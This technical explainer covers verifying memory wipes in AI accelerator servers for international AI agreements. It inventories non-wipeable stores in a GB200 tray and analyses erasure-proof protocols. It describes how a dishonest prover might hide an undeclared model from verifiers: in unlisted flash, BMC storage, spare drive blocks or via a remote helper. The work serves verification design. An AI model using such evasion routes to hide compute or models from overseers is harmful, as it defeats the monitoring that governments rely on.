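# What survives a memory wipe in an AI accelerator system: firmware, keys and one-time-programmable memory as limits on erasure proofs

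## What a memory wipe is for, and what makes a store non-wipeable

A memory wipe overwrites all the memory inside an agreed group of machines, so that no data from before the wipe remains there. In AI data centre monitoring, the prover owns and runs the hardware and claims to have wiped it. The verifier checks that claim without trusting the prover's hardware or software. The check is called an erasure proof, or proof of secure erasure (PoSE). *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a protocol in which a verifier seeks evidence that a prover has erased its memory while the protocol runs. In outline, the prover fills the memory with data the verifier chooses and must then return randomly picked pieces of it on demand.

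Some stores in a server never receive the verifier's data. These residual stores include fuses, key storage, the memory that holds start-up code, and the memory in which the wiping program runs. Their residual capacity is the number of old bytes they could still hold, and it limits what any erasure proof can show about the whole machine.

Memory wipes feature in proposals for verifying international agreements on AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that governments would need to verify each other's compliance because some parties may see a strategic benefit in cheating. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split verification into checking that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Memory wipes are for the second task.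 Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes the hardest case, in which the prover and verifier are hostile states, each working with all of its domestic companies.

Monitoring network traffic is a more obvious way to catch undeclared work than wiping memory. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes network taps that compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The verifier can later demand the data behind any fingerprint and have it checked against the declared work. But Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that taps at the edge of the data centre do not directly prevent covert workloads. The taps make it hard to get the results out, but the results can still be kept inside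 the data centre.

Suppose a prover trains a forbidden model in hours diverted from declared jobs. Training at the scale that worries governments is slow; Baker and colleagues count the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months as large-scale. The prover therefore has to store the half-trained model at the end of each week until work on it resumes. If memory is wiped every week, the prover must either lose the model, sneak it out past the network taps and back in, or hide it in a store that the wipe does not reach. For this reason, *Memory Wipes*, samdorey's account of early experiments at the engineering firm Amodo Design, presents wiping as a way to help verify that the declared workloads are complete, in combination with network taps, recomputation of declared work and protection against side channels (unintended signals such as radio emissions).

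A wipe gives no evidence about jobs that started and finished between two wipes, except that their results did not stay in the memory it covered. It covers a set of devices that have no connection to other storage while it runs, and it gives no evidence about machines outside this boundary. All the memory inside the boundary has to be full of the verifier's data at the same moment. If the prover wiped the drives one at a time, samdorey points out, an attacker could move the hidden data from drive to drive ahead of the wipe.

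Cankaya asks only that any evasion be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. A memory wipe can therefore leave some memory unerased, as long as the verifier knows how much.

### Two purposes of erasure

A much older reason to erase storage media is to keep secrets from whoever handles the equipment next. The standard American text is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2014 edition, by Kissel, Regenscheid and colleagues, describes sanitization as a process that makes access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) replaced that edition, and the aim is still to keep data confidential when media are discarded or reused.

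In that older setting, the owner wants the data gone, and an opponent later tries to recover it by opening the hardware or running recovery software. In verification, the owner is the suspect and may want to keep the data. The seriousness of a leftover therefore depends on the setting. A twelve-character administrator password left in a control chip is a serious failure when the server is sold. To a verifier, it is twelve bytes that cannot hold a workload's results, though a few bytes can matter when they form a key. By contrast, the weights of an undeclared model (the numbers that training produces) fill 70 gigabytes if there are 70 billion of them at one byte each. If the prover has encrypted them with a key that no buyer will ever have, a security officer preparing the server for sale can leave them in place. For the verifier, they are what the wipe was supposed to remove.

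Cryptographic erase, a common sanitization method, serves only one of the two purposes. The owner stores data in encrypted form and later destroys the key, leaving the encrypted data in place. This works well for keeping data from a stranger, provided the encryption is sound. It achieves nothing against a prover, because the encrypted data still occupies the drive and the prover may have kept a copy of the key elsewhere.

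So a sanitization certificate cannot replace an erasure proof, because it usually rests on the owner's word and the manufacturer's erase command. NIST's 2025 edition addresses how to establish trust in a vendor's implementation of these commands. But a verifier who follows Cankaya's threat model cannot rely on that trust, because the model treats every digital chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the relying party's own country made and assembled it. Conversely, an erasure proof that covers main memory but not key storage may satisfy a verifier and still leave the machine poorly prepared for sale.

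### The parts of a compute tray

samdorey counts as memory anything that stores information, from the registers inside a processor to the drives. In a modern AI rack these stores sit in compute trays, removable server units that slide in like drawers. The table describes one tray of a current design, the GB200, following the parts list that NVIDIA publishes for its own version.

| Part | In one GB200 tray | What it does | Where it keeps data |
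|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 4 Blackwell GPUs | The arithmetic of training and running AI models | High-bandwidth memory (HBM), packaged with the chip |
| Processors | 2 Grace CPUs | Run the operating system and feed the accelerators | DRAM, the ordinary working memory of a computer |
| Drives | 1 boot drive, 4 cache drives | Hold the operating system and fast local copies of data | Flash memory |
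| Network cards | 4 ConnectX-7 cards, 2 BlueField-3 units | Connect the tray to other trays, to storage and to the management network | Firmware flash; the BlueField units also have working memory of their own |
| Control chips | Baseboard management controller (BMC) and others | Start, monitor and manage the tray | Small memories and flash chips of their own |

The control chips are the easiest to overlook. A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer that lets an operator manage the server remotely, even when the main processors are off. The network cards can contain another BMC. NVIDIA lists management ports for the BMC of the BlueField units separately from the port for the tray's own BMC. For the newer GB300 tray, NVIDIA's *Appendix B* also lists a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that stores keys and records which software the machine started with.

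Trays of the same name also differ between builders. Supermicro's data sheet *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* allows up to eight cache-type drives in a tray, while NVIDIA's own tray has four. A verifier can start from the product name but has to work from the parts in the actual tray.

HBM, DRAM, and the caches and registers inside the processors are volatile, which means they lose their contents when the power goes off. The drives, firmware flash, read-only memory and fuses are non-volatile and keep their contents for years without power. If the verifier could watch the prover cut the power to a tray, its volatile memory would be erased without any cryptography. But the prover could first copy the hidden data to a drive, then load it back after the restart. Non-volatile stores are therefore the natural place to hide data that has to last from one period to the next.

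The drives are also slow to fill. Cankaya estimates that filling the volatile memory of a whole pod, a large block of linked servers, would take tens of minutes, and the drives hours. In a GB200 tray, the drives hold roughly ten times as much as the HBM and DRAM together, so a wipe that skips them to save time leaves most of the tray's capacity as residual capacity, unless the drives are physically outside the boundary.

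### Four senses of "non-wipeable"

Even a wipe that includes the drives will miss some memory. samdorey expects a small amount to be unwipeable and gives drivers and keys as reasons. "Unwipeable" can refer to four different obstacles, each with different possible remedies, so a verifier should ask which one the prover means.

**The store is physically unchangeable.** The clearest example is boot ROM, the read-only memory that holds the first instructions a chip runs. Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers often burn this code into the chip and that no electronic update can alter it afterwards, so some flaws in it cannot be patched. A store that nobody can write to after manufacture cannot hold results from the chip's workloads, so the verifier can leave it out of the residual capacity.

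The verifier needs to establish that the store really is read-only. Baker and colleagues describe a demanding way to do this, which is to take a random sample of chips, remove their layers one at a time, scan each layer with a microscope and compare the result with the claimed design. A hostile designer could still have put malicious code into the ROM from the start. That would weaken the verifier's confidence in what the chip reports, but it would not give the prover a place to save new data. Fuses need more care than ROM because an intact fuse can still change once.

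**Some stores can be overwritten, but the device will not start without their contents.** Firmware flash chips, for example, are small rewritable chips that hold the code and settings a BMC, network card or server board loads at power-on. The prover could overwrite them with random data and pass any challenge about them, but the device would fail at the next restart. A technician would then have to restore each such chip in the rack with external equipment.

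The verifier can still check the contents instead of replacing them. If every byte of the flash chip matches a reference copy, including the parts that should be empty, the chip has no room for hidden data. The difficulty is getting a reading and a reference copy that can be trusted. The usual method is attestation, in which a device sends a signed report on its own firmware. If the verifier distrusts the designer's reference values, Baker and colleagues suggest that the two parties create their own by emulating a correct start-up together. Replacing the chip with one supplied by the verifier would also work in principle.

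**The store can change only through an interface that neither party controls.** Flash drives contain more memory than the computer can address. A controller inside the drive assigns each write to a physical block and keeps spare blocks to replace worn ones. When the prover fills every address, some blocks remain outside the address range and may still hold old data. The computer has no ordinary command for reading those blocks, so a successful challenge doesn't show that they were erased.

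*Security of IoT Device* (2022), an analysis of leftover data in flash memory, reports that reading every physical block is the most reliable check but takes too much time and money to be practical. It proposes building the check into the controller instead. That would suit an owner who trusts the drive, but in the prover-verifier setting the verifier would have to rely on the controller's own firmware, which it has no reason to trust. The verifier's remaining options are to get help from the manufacturer, access the flash chips directly on a sample of drives, or have the drives removed from the boundary. Otherwise, it has to count the whole spare area as residual capacity.

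A program that wipes memory by overwriting it must itself occupy some of that memory, along with the parts of the operating system it needs and some working space. If it overwrites itself, the wipe stops. samdorey reports that in a trial on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, mistakes about which memory was safe to erase crashed the machine or led the operating system to kill the program. The working version erased more than 1,900 MB of the board's 2 GB.

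Engineering can shrink this remainder more directly than the others. The developers stripped even the display drivers from the Raspberry Pi's system image, and the Pi loaded that image over the network so that no memory card had to hold a copy. For AI servers, samdorey expects the unwiped total to be below 1 GiB. This is a target for future work, not a measurement, and reaching it requires slimming down the accelerators' drivers. The verifier can try to check whatever stays in memory against a known copy of the program, as with firmware.

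One chip can meet more than one of these descriptions. Firmware flash is necessary for start-up, and much of it accepts only updates signed by the chip designer, through an interface that the parties do not control. The signature requirement also keeps the prover from writing arbitrary data by the official route, but how much this helps the verifier depends on who holds the signing key. Baker and colleagues list abuse of signing authority among the problems that arise when the hardware designer is untrusted. In Cankaya's threat model, a designer that is a company in the prover's country is on the prover's side.

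## Listing every store in an accelerator server

An erasure proof covers only the memory the verifier asks about. If a flash chip is missing from the verifier's list, nobody fills it, checks its contents or counts its bytes in the residual capacity. The work therefore starts with an inventory of every store inside the boundary.

Manufacturers already write partial inventories for customers who handle secrets. These are usually called statements of volatility, though some companies call them certificates or letters. According to a customer's request on NVIDIA's developer forum, *P6000 letter of volatility*, such a document generally lists all the volatile and non-volatile memories, the kind of data in each, whether the user can access it, and how to erase it.

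These documents can be hard to get. In *Letter of Vloatility*, Benny asked the same forum for the letters for two network cards. An NVIDIA employee replied that the company does not typically publish letters for its network adapters there, and sent him to the support portal or a sales representative with the exact part numbers. Some manufacturers may also require a non-disclosure agreement. A verifier should therefore ask well before the first wipe and get each document directly from the manufacturer, since a copy from the prover could have rows missing.

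### Reading a statement of volatility

Dell's statement for the PowerEdge R740, a general-purpose server, has an unusually full set of columns. For each item it lists the quantity, size and type of memory, such as flash or EEPROM (a small rewritable chip that keeps its contents without power). A "reference designator" identifies the chip's position on the circuit board so that an inspector can find it. The other columns cover the memory's purpose, whether the operating system or user programs can write to it in normal operation, how data gets into it, what write-protects it, and how to clear it.

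The column on writing can mislead a verifier. The R740's BMC, which Dell calls iDRAC, has a 4 MB flash chip for its start-up code, and the entry for whether the operating system can write to it is "no". According to the next columns, data reaches the chip through the BMC, whose own firmware controls the write protection. The prover runs the BMC as well as the operating system, so the verifier has to treat the chip as writable, although a security officer can take the "no" as a sign that customer files do not end up there.

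The column on clearing helps to show why a store is non-wipeable. Dell states that the user cannot completely clear the same chip, although a built-in function for retiring the server removes logs and user data. Dell also states that no utility can clear the chip that holds the start-up settings of another server, the PowerEdge XR11, and that the server does not function if the chip's contents are corrupted. The verifier will have to check the contents of that chip instead of overwriting them.

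Each statement also has a limited scope. Dell's statement for the PowerEdge XE8545 excludes optional parts that are not soldered to the motherboard. These include processors, remote access controllers and storage controllers, which have separate documents. A verifier who reads only the server's statement would miss every store on those parts.

Units also need attention, because manufacturers give some sizes in bits and others in bytes, which differ by a factor of eight. Dell's statement for the PowerEdge XE7100 lists 128 Mbit for a chip on one board and 2 KB for a chip on another. It gives the size of two programmable logic chips as "4K (LE)", which is a count of logic elements, the building blocks of the chip's circuits, rather than bytes.

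### The Jetson Thor certificate and the fuses it omits

Jetson Thor is a computer module for robots, so it would not appear in a data centre rack. It is still a useful test case, because NVIDIA has published both a certificate of volatility and detailed fuse documentation for it. The certificate, which NVIDIA (2025) issued in June and revised in July, lists three stores:

- 128 GB of LPDDR5X, a low-power type of DRAM, which serves as system memory. The instruction for clearing it is to turn the power off.
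- 512 Mbit of flash, or 64 MB, which holds the bootloader, the code that starts the operating system.
- A 256-byte EEPROM, which holds information about the module, such as its board number.

The module's flash and EEPROM are both rewritable, but the module needs their contents. NVIDIA gives commands for erasing each. Erasing the flash prevents the module from restarting until a technician reloads it from another computer. Erasing the EEPROM makes the normal reloading procedure fail, so NVIDIA advises saving the contents first and links to a workaround.

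The certificate also covers connections. The module has no USB socket, but it passes USB signals to the board it plugs into, and NVIDIA notes that these could support a USB memory stick. This connection belongs in a verifier's inventory because it could bring extra storage inside the boundary.

The certificate lists no fuses. NVIDIA's *Fuse Configuration File* lists 23 fuse fields that the buyer of a Jetson Thor can program, with a total nominal size of 408 bytes. Nine 32-byte keys take up 288 of those bytes, and a fingerprint of the buyer's public keys takes up 64. The rest hold identity numbers and settings. The usable total is about 398 bytes because some fields are shorter than their nominal size.

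Fuses fit the certificate's definition of non-volatile memory, but the certificate doesn't list them. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* explains that a fuse bit, once set to 1, can never go back to 0. It also describes a boot ROM on the chip, which the certificate omits too. The certificate leaves out two more items that appear in other NVIDIA documents. *Factory Secure Key and Expansion Key Provisioning* describes a key built into the chip's logic, and *NvSys Structure Changes* mentions a 512-bit identity number in Thor chips, along with fuses that disable parts of them.

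The omitted memory holds only 408 bytes, too little to store a model, but the omission shows that even a manufacturer's signed-off list can leave out a whole class of memory, including the one that holds keys. Anyone can find the gap for Jetson Thor by comparing public documents, but if a data centre accelerator has no public fuse list, the verifier would have to know to ask about fuses.

### Finding stores in product briefs and board statements

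Where no statement exists, ordinary product documents give some of the same information. NVIDIA (2022) published a product brief for the H100 PCIe, an accelerator on a plug-in card, that describes the card for server builders. Its memory table has one entry, 80 GB of HBM. Three smaller stores appear elsewhere in the brief:

- The product specifications give an 8 Mbit EEPROM, or 1 MB, for the VBIOS, the card's start-up code.
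- The software specifications give the address of an inventory EEPROM, which identifies the card to the server, but not its size.
- The brief lists a minimum firmware version for the "CEC", the chip that handles secure boot. A chip with its own firmware must keep that firmware somewhere, but the brief gives no size for it.

The brief also lists two other addresses on the card's management bus as reserved, without naming what uses them. They may have nothing to do with storage, but a verifier should ask what they are for. Every firmware version or bus address in a document is a reason to look for a chip.

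A server board has many more small stores. BCM's *Statement of Volatility for HPM-GNRUAA-A1R Product* (2025) lists those on a current board and gives a size for almost every one. The largest non-volatile stores are two 64 MB chips, one for the BIOS (the start-up code of the main processors) and one for the BMC. Two chips for network settings hold 16 MB and 1 MB, and the controllers for USB and SATA drives have 512 KB each. Including the smaller entries, the board has about 146 MB of non-volatile memory.

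Two entries don't give a definite size to add to that sum. For the Trusted Platform Module, BCM refers the reader to the data sheets of two possible suppliers, so even the make of the chip is unspecified. The statement also lists 4 KB of one-time-programmable memory for the settings of the power chips, at three positions on the board, with "N/A" as the clearing procedure. The 4 KB could be the total or the amount in each chip, so the cautious figure is 12 KB.

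BCM's statement also wrongly classes all the board's components as non-volatile. One of them, the BMC's 512 MB of SDRAM, is volatile. A verifier who copied the row would overstate the board's permanent storage by more than a factor of four. The opposite mistake would be worse, because the verifier could then believe that a power cut would clear a permanent store.

Supermicro's *Statement of Volatility* (2023) has a similar problem. It marks the processors as non-volatile, yet its procedure for clearing them is to remove the power and battery for five minutes. It also gives no sizes. It is more useful for its coverage, which includes five assemblies of one server rather than only the main board. The drive backplane (the board that the drives plug into), the power supply, a riser and another small card contain nine non-volatile chips between them. Supermicro gives full part numbers for some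 of these chips, so a reader can look up their sizes in the chip makers' data sheets.

### A GB200 tray, part by part

It is easiest to start an inventory of a GB200 tray with the large stores, because their sizes are published. NVIDIA (2026) lists up to 13.5 TB of HBM and 17 TB of LPDDR5X for a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Each of the rack's 18 trays therefore has up to 750 GB of HBM and about 944 GB of LPDDR5X. GIGABYTE lists 480 GB per CPU for a server with the same types of chip, which would make 960 GB in a tray with two CPUs. The 16 GB difference probably comes from rounding, but it is about a hundred times the non-volatile memory on BCM's board. The verifier needs to know the exact capacity of the installed chips before filling them.

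For the drives, samdorey assumes 15 TB. In GIGABYTE's server, four of the drive bays connect through an optional BlueField-3 unit, which has its own processors and flash storage. A wiping program on the main processors may not reach everything attached to the unit, so the inventory should record how each store connects as well as its size.

The control chips have fewer published sizes. NVIDIA's release notes for the newer GB300 system list separate software for the BMC, the network cards and the HMC, a second management controller for the accelerator modules. NVIDIA's documentation also distinguishes internal roots of trust, where the circuit that checks the firmware is inside the chip it protects, from external ones, where the circuit is in an additional chip with firmware and keys.

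The BMC deserves the most attention because its storage varies so much. BCM's board has 64 MB of BMC flash, while Dell's XE8545 has a 4 MB chip plus an 8 GB flash store. If a GB200 tray had an 8 GB store that nobody wiped or checked, samdorey's target of less than 1 GiB of unwiped memory would be impossible to meet.

A full rack has more stores outside the compute trays. *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and Future Outlook* (Young, 2025) lists nine switch trays, two management switches and eight power shelves for NVIDIA's GB300 rack. Each shelf has six power supplies. If each of the 48 supplies contained two non-volatile control chips, like the supply in Supermicro's statement, the power supplies alone would add 96 chips. The switch trays run their own Linux-based operating system, so they need working memory and storage. samdorey lists wiping network switches as an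 unsolved problem.

samdorey has also estimated where the memory of a GB200 system sits and how much of it is non-wipeable. Estimates are enough for planning a wipe, but a verifier needs a document or an inspected chip behind each number. In the table below, "unknown" means that none of the named documents gives a size for the GB200 part. Sizes from other products are there only for scale.

The fourth column uses labels for the four senses of "non-wipeable": fixed, needed (for start-up or servicing), restricted (to a controller or security chip) and in use (by the wiping program or other running software).

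| Store | Size | Contents | Why non-wipeable | Source for the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM of 4 GPUs | About 750 GB | Models and working data | In use (small part) | NVIDIA, rack total divided by 18 |
| LPDDR5X of 2 CPUs | 944 to 960 GB | Operating system, programs, data | In use (small part) | NVIDIA; GIGABYTE |
| Drives | About 15 TB | Operating system, copies of data | Restricted (spare area) | samdorey |
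| GPU firmware flash | Unknown; 1 MB on an H100 PCIe card | Start-up code | Needed | NVIDIA |
| Inventory EEPROMs | Unknown; 256 bytes on Jetson Thor | Part and board numbers | Needed | NVIDIA |
| CPU firmware flash | Unknown; 64 MB on a BCM board | Start-up code and settings | Needed | BCM |
| BMC flash | Unknown; 64 MB on a BCM board, 4 MB plus 8 GB in a Dell server | BMC software, logs | Needed | BCM; Dell |
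| BMC working memory | Unknown; 512 MB on a BCM board | Running BMC software | In use | BCM |
| HMC flash and working memory | Unknown | Management software | Needed; in use | None |
| External root-of-trust chips | Unknown | Keys, firmware | Restricted | None |
| Programmable logic | Unknown; 84 KB on a BCM board | Circuit configuration | Needed | BCM |
| Network card flash | Unknown; 16 MB and 1 MB chips on a BCM board | Firmware and settings | Needed | BCM |
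| BlueField-3 DRAM and flash storage | Unknown | A separate operating system and its data | In use; restricted (spare area) | None |
| Trusted Platform Module, if fitted | Unknown | Keys, start-up records | Restricted | None |
| Power-chip settings | Unknown; 4 to 12 KB on a BCM board | Voltages and limits | Fixed once written | BCM |
| Fuses in CPUs and GPUs | Unknown; at least 398 bytes on Jetson Thor | Keys, identity numbers, settings | Fixed once set | NVIDIA |
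| Boot ROM | Unknown | First instructions | Fixed | None |
| Caches, registers and boot SRAM | Unknown | Data in current use | In use | None |
| Optical modules, if fitted | Unknown | Identity data, firmware | Needed | None |
| Switches and power supplies outside the tray | Unknown | Operating systems, firmware, settings | Needed; in use | None |

The first three rows hold nearly all the known capacity, but an erasure proof can fill most of it. The residual capacity depends on the rows with unknown sizes. To be safe, a verifier should enter the largest capacity that the chip could plausibly have for each of these rows, rather than zero, until a better figure is available.

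### Checking the list against the hardware

The documents describe a product as designed, while software can quickly list the devices actually connected. That list is useful for finding honest mistakes, but it is weak evidence against a dishonest prover, who controls the software and could leave a device out. Even if the prover is honest, the list may omit a chip that is not connected to the main processors.

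**Board inspection** does not depend on the prover's software. An inspector removes the covers and heat sinks, photographs both sides of every board, and matches each chip to a row in the inventory by its reference designator. Any chip without a row needs an explanation. So does any empty position that should hold a chip, because it suggests that the board is a different version from the one in the statement. If the verifier can buy the same tray independently, photographs of that tray provide a second reference. Outside parts lists may also exist for commercial racks. For example, the research firm SemiAnalysis sells one for the VR NVL72, a successor to the GB200 rack.

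**Part numbers** let the verifier look up each chip's capacity in the manufacturer's data sheet. The verifier needs the complete part number, because memory chips that look alike can have very different capacities, and their part numbers sometimes differ by only one character. A dishonest prover could also relabel a chip. The verifier can test for this by removing a few chips from their boards and using its own equipment to measure how much data each one holds.

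**X-ray images** can show chips that a photograph misses, such as one under a metal shield or a second piece of silicon stacked inside a package. They are most useful for comparing many trays with a reference tray the verifier has already examined. Chip capacity cannot be reliably determined from an X-ray, and thick metal or dense packages, such as a GPU with its HBM, can obscure details.

**Teardown** reveals more but destroys the part. The verifier picks trays at random, takes them apart and opens selected chips. To examine the silicon itself, the verifier scans it layer by layer under a microscope, as Baker and colleagues describe. The verifier should select the hardware only after the prover has committed to the inventory and can no longer swap anything.

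Random sampling is more likely to detect tampering when the prover has altered more trays. If 5% of the trays in a large data centre contain an unlisted store, a sample of 59 trays has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.95. If only one of 1,000 trays is altered, the same sample has a 5.9% chance of including it. One extra drive could hold the 70 GB model from the earlier example, so a prover may need to alter only one tray.

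Tearing down a sample of trays cannot replace a cheaper check of every tray. Inspectors can photograph and X-ray all trays to look for anything large enough to matter on its own, while teardown tests whether the chips that look right are the listed ones. After the inspection, seals or cameras have to guard against undetected changes to the trays, and any tray that returns from repair needs a new check before the next wipe.

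## Overwriting the main memory and proving it

An erasure proof can cover almost all of the 1.7 TB of HBM and DRAM in a GB200 tray, and most of the roughly 15 TB on its drives. It has three steps:

1. Fill: the prover writes data that the verifier has determined into every block of the memory. samdorey uses blocks of 32 bytes, so 130 GiB of memory contains about 4.4 billion of them.
2. Challenge: the verifier picks a block at random and asks what it contains. The prover cannot predict which block comes next, so it has to keep all of them.
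3. Time limit: the verifier accepts the answer only if it is correct and arrives before a deadline. It then repeats the challenge with other blocks.

Without the deadline, a correct answer would not show that the block was in the memory, because the prover could have fetched it from another machine or calculated it after receiving the challenge.

The verifier does not have to trust the wiping program, because a dishonest program still has to produce the right answers in time. But even an honest prover has trouble filling the memory, because the operating system gives each program virtual addresses and decides which physical memory to use for them. If memory runs short, it moves some of the data to a drive, so a program that has written to all its addresses may have left some physical memory untouched. samdorey tried a Linux feature that exposes the physical memory directly, but the operating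 system still moved data to the drive or shut the program down. Running the wiping program in the kernel, the core of the operating system, solves this because the program can switch this behaviour off there.

### Streaming the data or generating it

The verifier can send all the data over the network (streaming), or send a short random seed from which the device generates the data. In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) trace streaming to a 2010 protocol by Perito and Tsudik. The verifier sends a random value as large as the device's memory, and the device returns an HMAC (a keyed fingerprint) of the whole value. The key is the last part of the value to arrive, so the device cannot start the calculation early and discard what it has already used. Perito and Tsudik gave only an informal argument for the protocol's security.

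In 2011, Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs published a protocol that needs only a short seed to generate the data. The blocks of data have to depend on one another. If each block were just the hash of the seed and the block's number, the prover could leave the memory as it was and calculate any block on demand. One hash takes about 24 nanoseconds at the speed samdorey measured on a server processor.

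The protocol arranges them in a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each node n has a label:

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

H is the hash function, p₁ to pₖ are the nodes with arrows leading to n, and ‖ means joining the data end to end. The prover cannot calculate the label of n until it has the labels of p₁ to pₖ. The labels of certain nodes, the outputs, fill the memory.

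The work in the 2011 protocol grows with the square of the memory size, which is tolerable for a few kilobytes. For 4.4 billion blocks, ignoring constant factors, it comes to about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ hashes, which would take nearly 15,000 years at samdorey's measured speed. In 2014, Karvelas and Kiayias reduced the work to little more than proportional to the memory size, but their proof guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

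Bursuc and colleagues designed a graph that avoids both problems. Suppose the graph has m outputs and the prover stores only k labels, where k is less than m. Whichever labels it stores, at least m − k outputs lie at the end of a chain of γ (gamma) or more unstored labels. This property is called depth-robustness. The prover has to calculate such a chain one hash after another, so extra processors do not help. If the deadline leaves no time for γ hashes, the prover cannot answer a challenge about any of those outputs. The prover can also overwrite intermediate labels as it goes, so it needs very little memory beyond the part it is filling.

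### Protection against outside help

The earlier protocols assume that the device is isolated during the proof, because otherwise it could forward each challenge to a second machine that holds the right data. In 2019, Trujillo-Rasua proposed replacing isolation with timed challenges, but did not calculate how likely a cheating device was to pass.

Bursuc and colleagues supplied that calculation in 2024. They define security as a game between a verifier and two cooperating attackers, the device itself and a distant helper. The helper has unlimited computing power and storage, knows all the past challenges, and can rewrite the device's memory before each new one. It is too far away to respond between a challenge and its answer. During that interval, the device has only the M bits in its memory and can make at most q calls to the hash function. The attackers win if the device answers all r challenges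 correctly.

If q is less than γ and each label has w bits, the attackers' chance of winning is at most

(⌈M/w⌉ / m)ʳ + 2⁻ʷ

The second term is negligible for 256-bit labels. The first is the share of the labels that fits into M bits, raised to the power of the number of challenges. In the paper's example, malware needs 6 KB of a 100 KB memory. Its probability of surviving is about 0.94 for a single challenge and about one in a thousand for 112 challenges.

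This bound applies to attackers that never guess. They may compress, cut up or combine labels in any way, but they call the hash function only on valid inputs and return only correct answers. For attackers without this restriction, the proven bound is weaker because w − log₂(m × q) replaces the label size w. With 4.4 billion labels and the 40,900 hash calls that samdorey allows a cheater, the bound is what it would be if the prover could store each 256-bit label in about 209 bits. The theorem therefore does not rule out a prover that keeps 24 of the 130 GiB (18%) for itself. Bursuc and colleagues describe no attack that achieves this, and they leave closing the gap to future work.

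They also prove a bound for a streaming protocol, which holds however fast the attacker can compute. That proof leaves a gap of only about one bit per block, or 520 MiB of the same memory.

The protection against a distant helper is incomplete for AI verification. The helper cannot answer the challenges, but it can store the device's old data and send it back after the last challenge. A prover that wants to keep an undeclared model would use a helper this way. This matters less when the aim is to clear malware from a device before installing new software. For AI verification, the wipe therefore still needs isolation, and the verifier has to establish that isolation by means other than the erasure proof.

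### Comparison on small devices

Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven protocols on three microcontrollers, the small processors found in household devices. The verifier was a laptop about a metre away, connected over Bluetooth. The table shows each protocol's total time on two of the microcontrollers, with the fastest hash function they tried for that protocol.

| Protocol | Source of the fill | Memory erased, in theory | Allows for outside help | 8 KB on the CC2652 | 2 KB on the F5529 |
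|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik, 2010 | Streamed | All, but no formal proof | No | 23.2 s | 2.9 s |
| Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, 2011 | Generated | All | No | 1.9 s | 10.0 s |
| Karvelas and Kiayias, 2014 | Generated | 1/32 | No | 1.3 s | 16.7 s |
| Karame and Li, 2015 | Streamed | All, but no formal proof | No | 23.3 s | 2.9 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, streaming | Streamed | 90% | Yes | 29.7 s | 6.8 s |
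| Bursuc and colleagues, full graph | Generated | 90% | Yes | 8.7 s | 31.1 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, light graph | Generated | 90% | Yes | 7.2 s | 18.3 s |

No protocol was best on both devices. The streaming protocols were the slowest on the CC2652 and the fastest on the F5529. Gil-Pons and colleagues attribute this difference to the Bluetooth hardware. The CC2652's built-in module has a high overhead for each message, while the F5529 used a simpler module.

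The 90% in the table follows from the choice of 71 challenges, which gives a cheating device at most one chance in a thousand of passing. Reaching 99% would take almost 700 challenges by the formula above.

These experiments measured the speed of programs that erased a fixed array of a few kilobytes rather than the whole memory, so they do not show that any device was clean afterwards. The volatile memory of a GB200 tray is also about 200 million times larger than 8 KB, and a protocol whose work grows with the square of the memory size becomes impractical at much smaller sizes than that.

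The light graph does not suit a data centre either. It saves work by using short chains of hashes (16 in the paper's example). A server processor can calculate 16 hashes in about 0.4 microseconds, which is less time than a challenge takes to cross the network.

### Wipe times on an AI server

samdorey tested the full graph on a server with NVIDIA H200 accelerators and a 32-core AMD processor. The published results are a correction. The original post left out part of the requirement that only labels at the end of long chains may fill the memory, so wipe times quoted from that version are unreliable.

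The condition for security is q < γ: a cheater must not have time to recalculate a missing label before the deadline. samdorey measured a rate of 40.9 million hashes per second on the processor and assumed that a challenge and its answer take 1 millisecond. This gives

q = 40,900,000 × 0.001 = 40,900

In this graph γ has to be a power of two, and the next one above 40,900 is 65,536.

The 1 millisecond figure is meant as a safe overestimate, since reading from memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and fast data centre switches add only microseconds. A shorter deadline would give a cheater less time. The margin in the hash rate is smaller, because a cheater at the measured speed needs 1.6 milliseconds for 65,536 hashes, and a chip that calculates the chain twice as fast would break the condition. The verifier has to set γ for the fastest hardware the prover might have, which may be faster than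 the test server.

The accelerators could also help the main processor cheat, or the reverse. samdorey therefore uses BLAKE3, which is fast on the accelerators, for the HBM, and a function built from the AES cipher, which is fast on the main processor, for the DRAM and drives. The AES-based function is not a cryptographic hash, but samdorey argues that it is enough if nobody can obtain an output without doing the calculation. However, functions of this type are normally guaranteed secure only against someone who does not know the key, and the prover has to know it to fill the memory. A verifier should ask for a separate analysis before relying on the AES-based function.

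Filling 130 GiB from one large graph would require computing 9.1 trillion labels, more than 2,000 for each label kept in memory. At the measured hash rate, this would take 61 hours. samdorey therefore split the memory into chunks, each with its own graph. With γ at 65,536, a chunk can be as small as 2 MiB. Bursuc and colleagues prove that separate graphs with the same γ keep their protection when combined. Their formula gives about 550 hashes per stored label for a 2 MiB chunk, roughly a quarter of the work needed with one large graph, and the processor can work on many chunks at once.

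With chunks, samdorey estimates that the HBM and DRAM of a GB200 tray would take 2,565 seconds, or about 43 minutes. The estimate comes from scaling up the test results to the tray's memory sizes. The tray has different processors and accelerators from the test server, so the real time could be longer or shorter.

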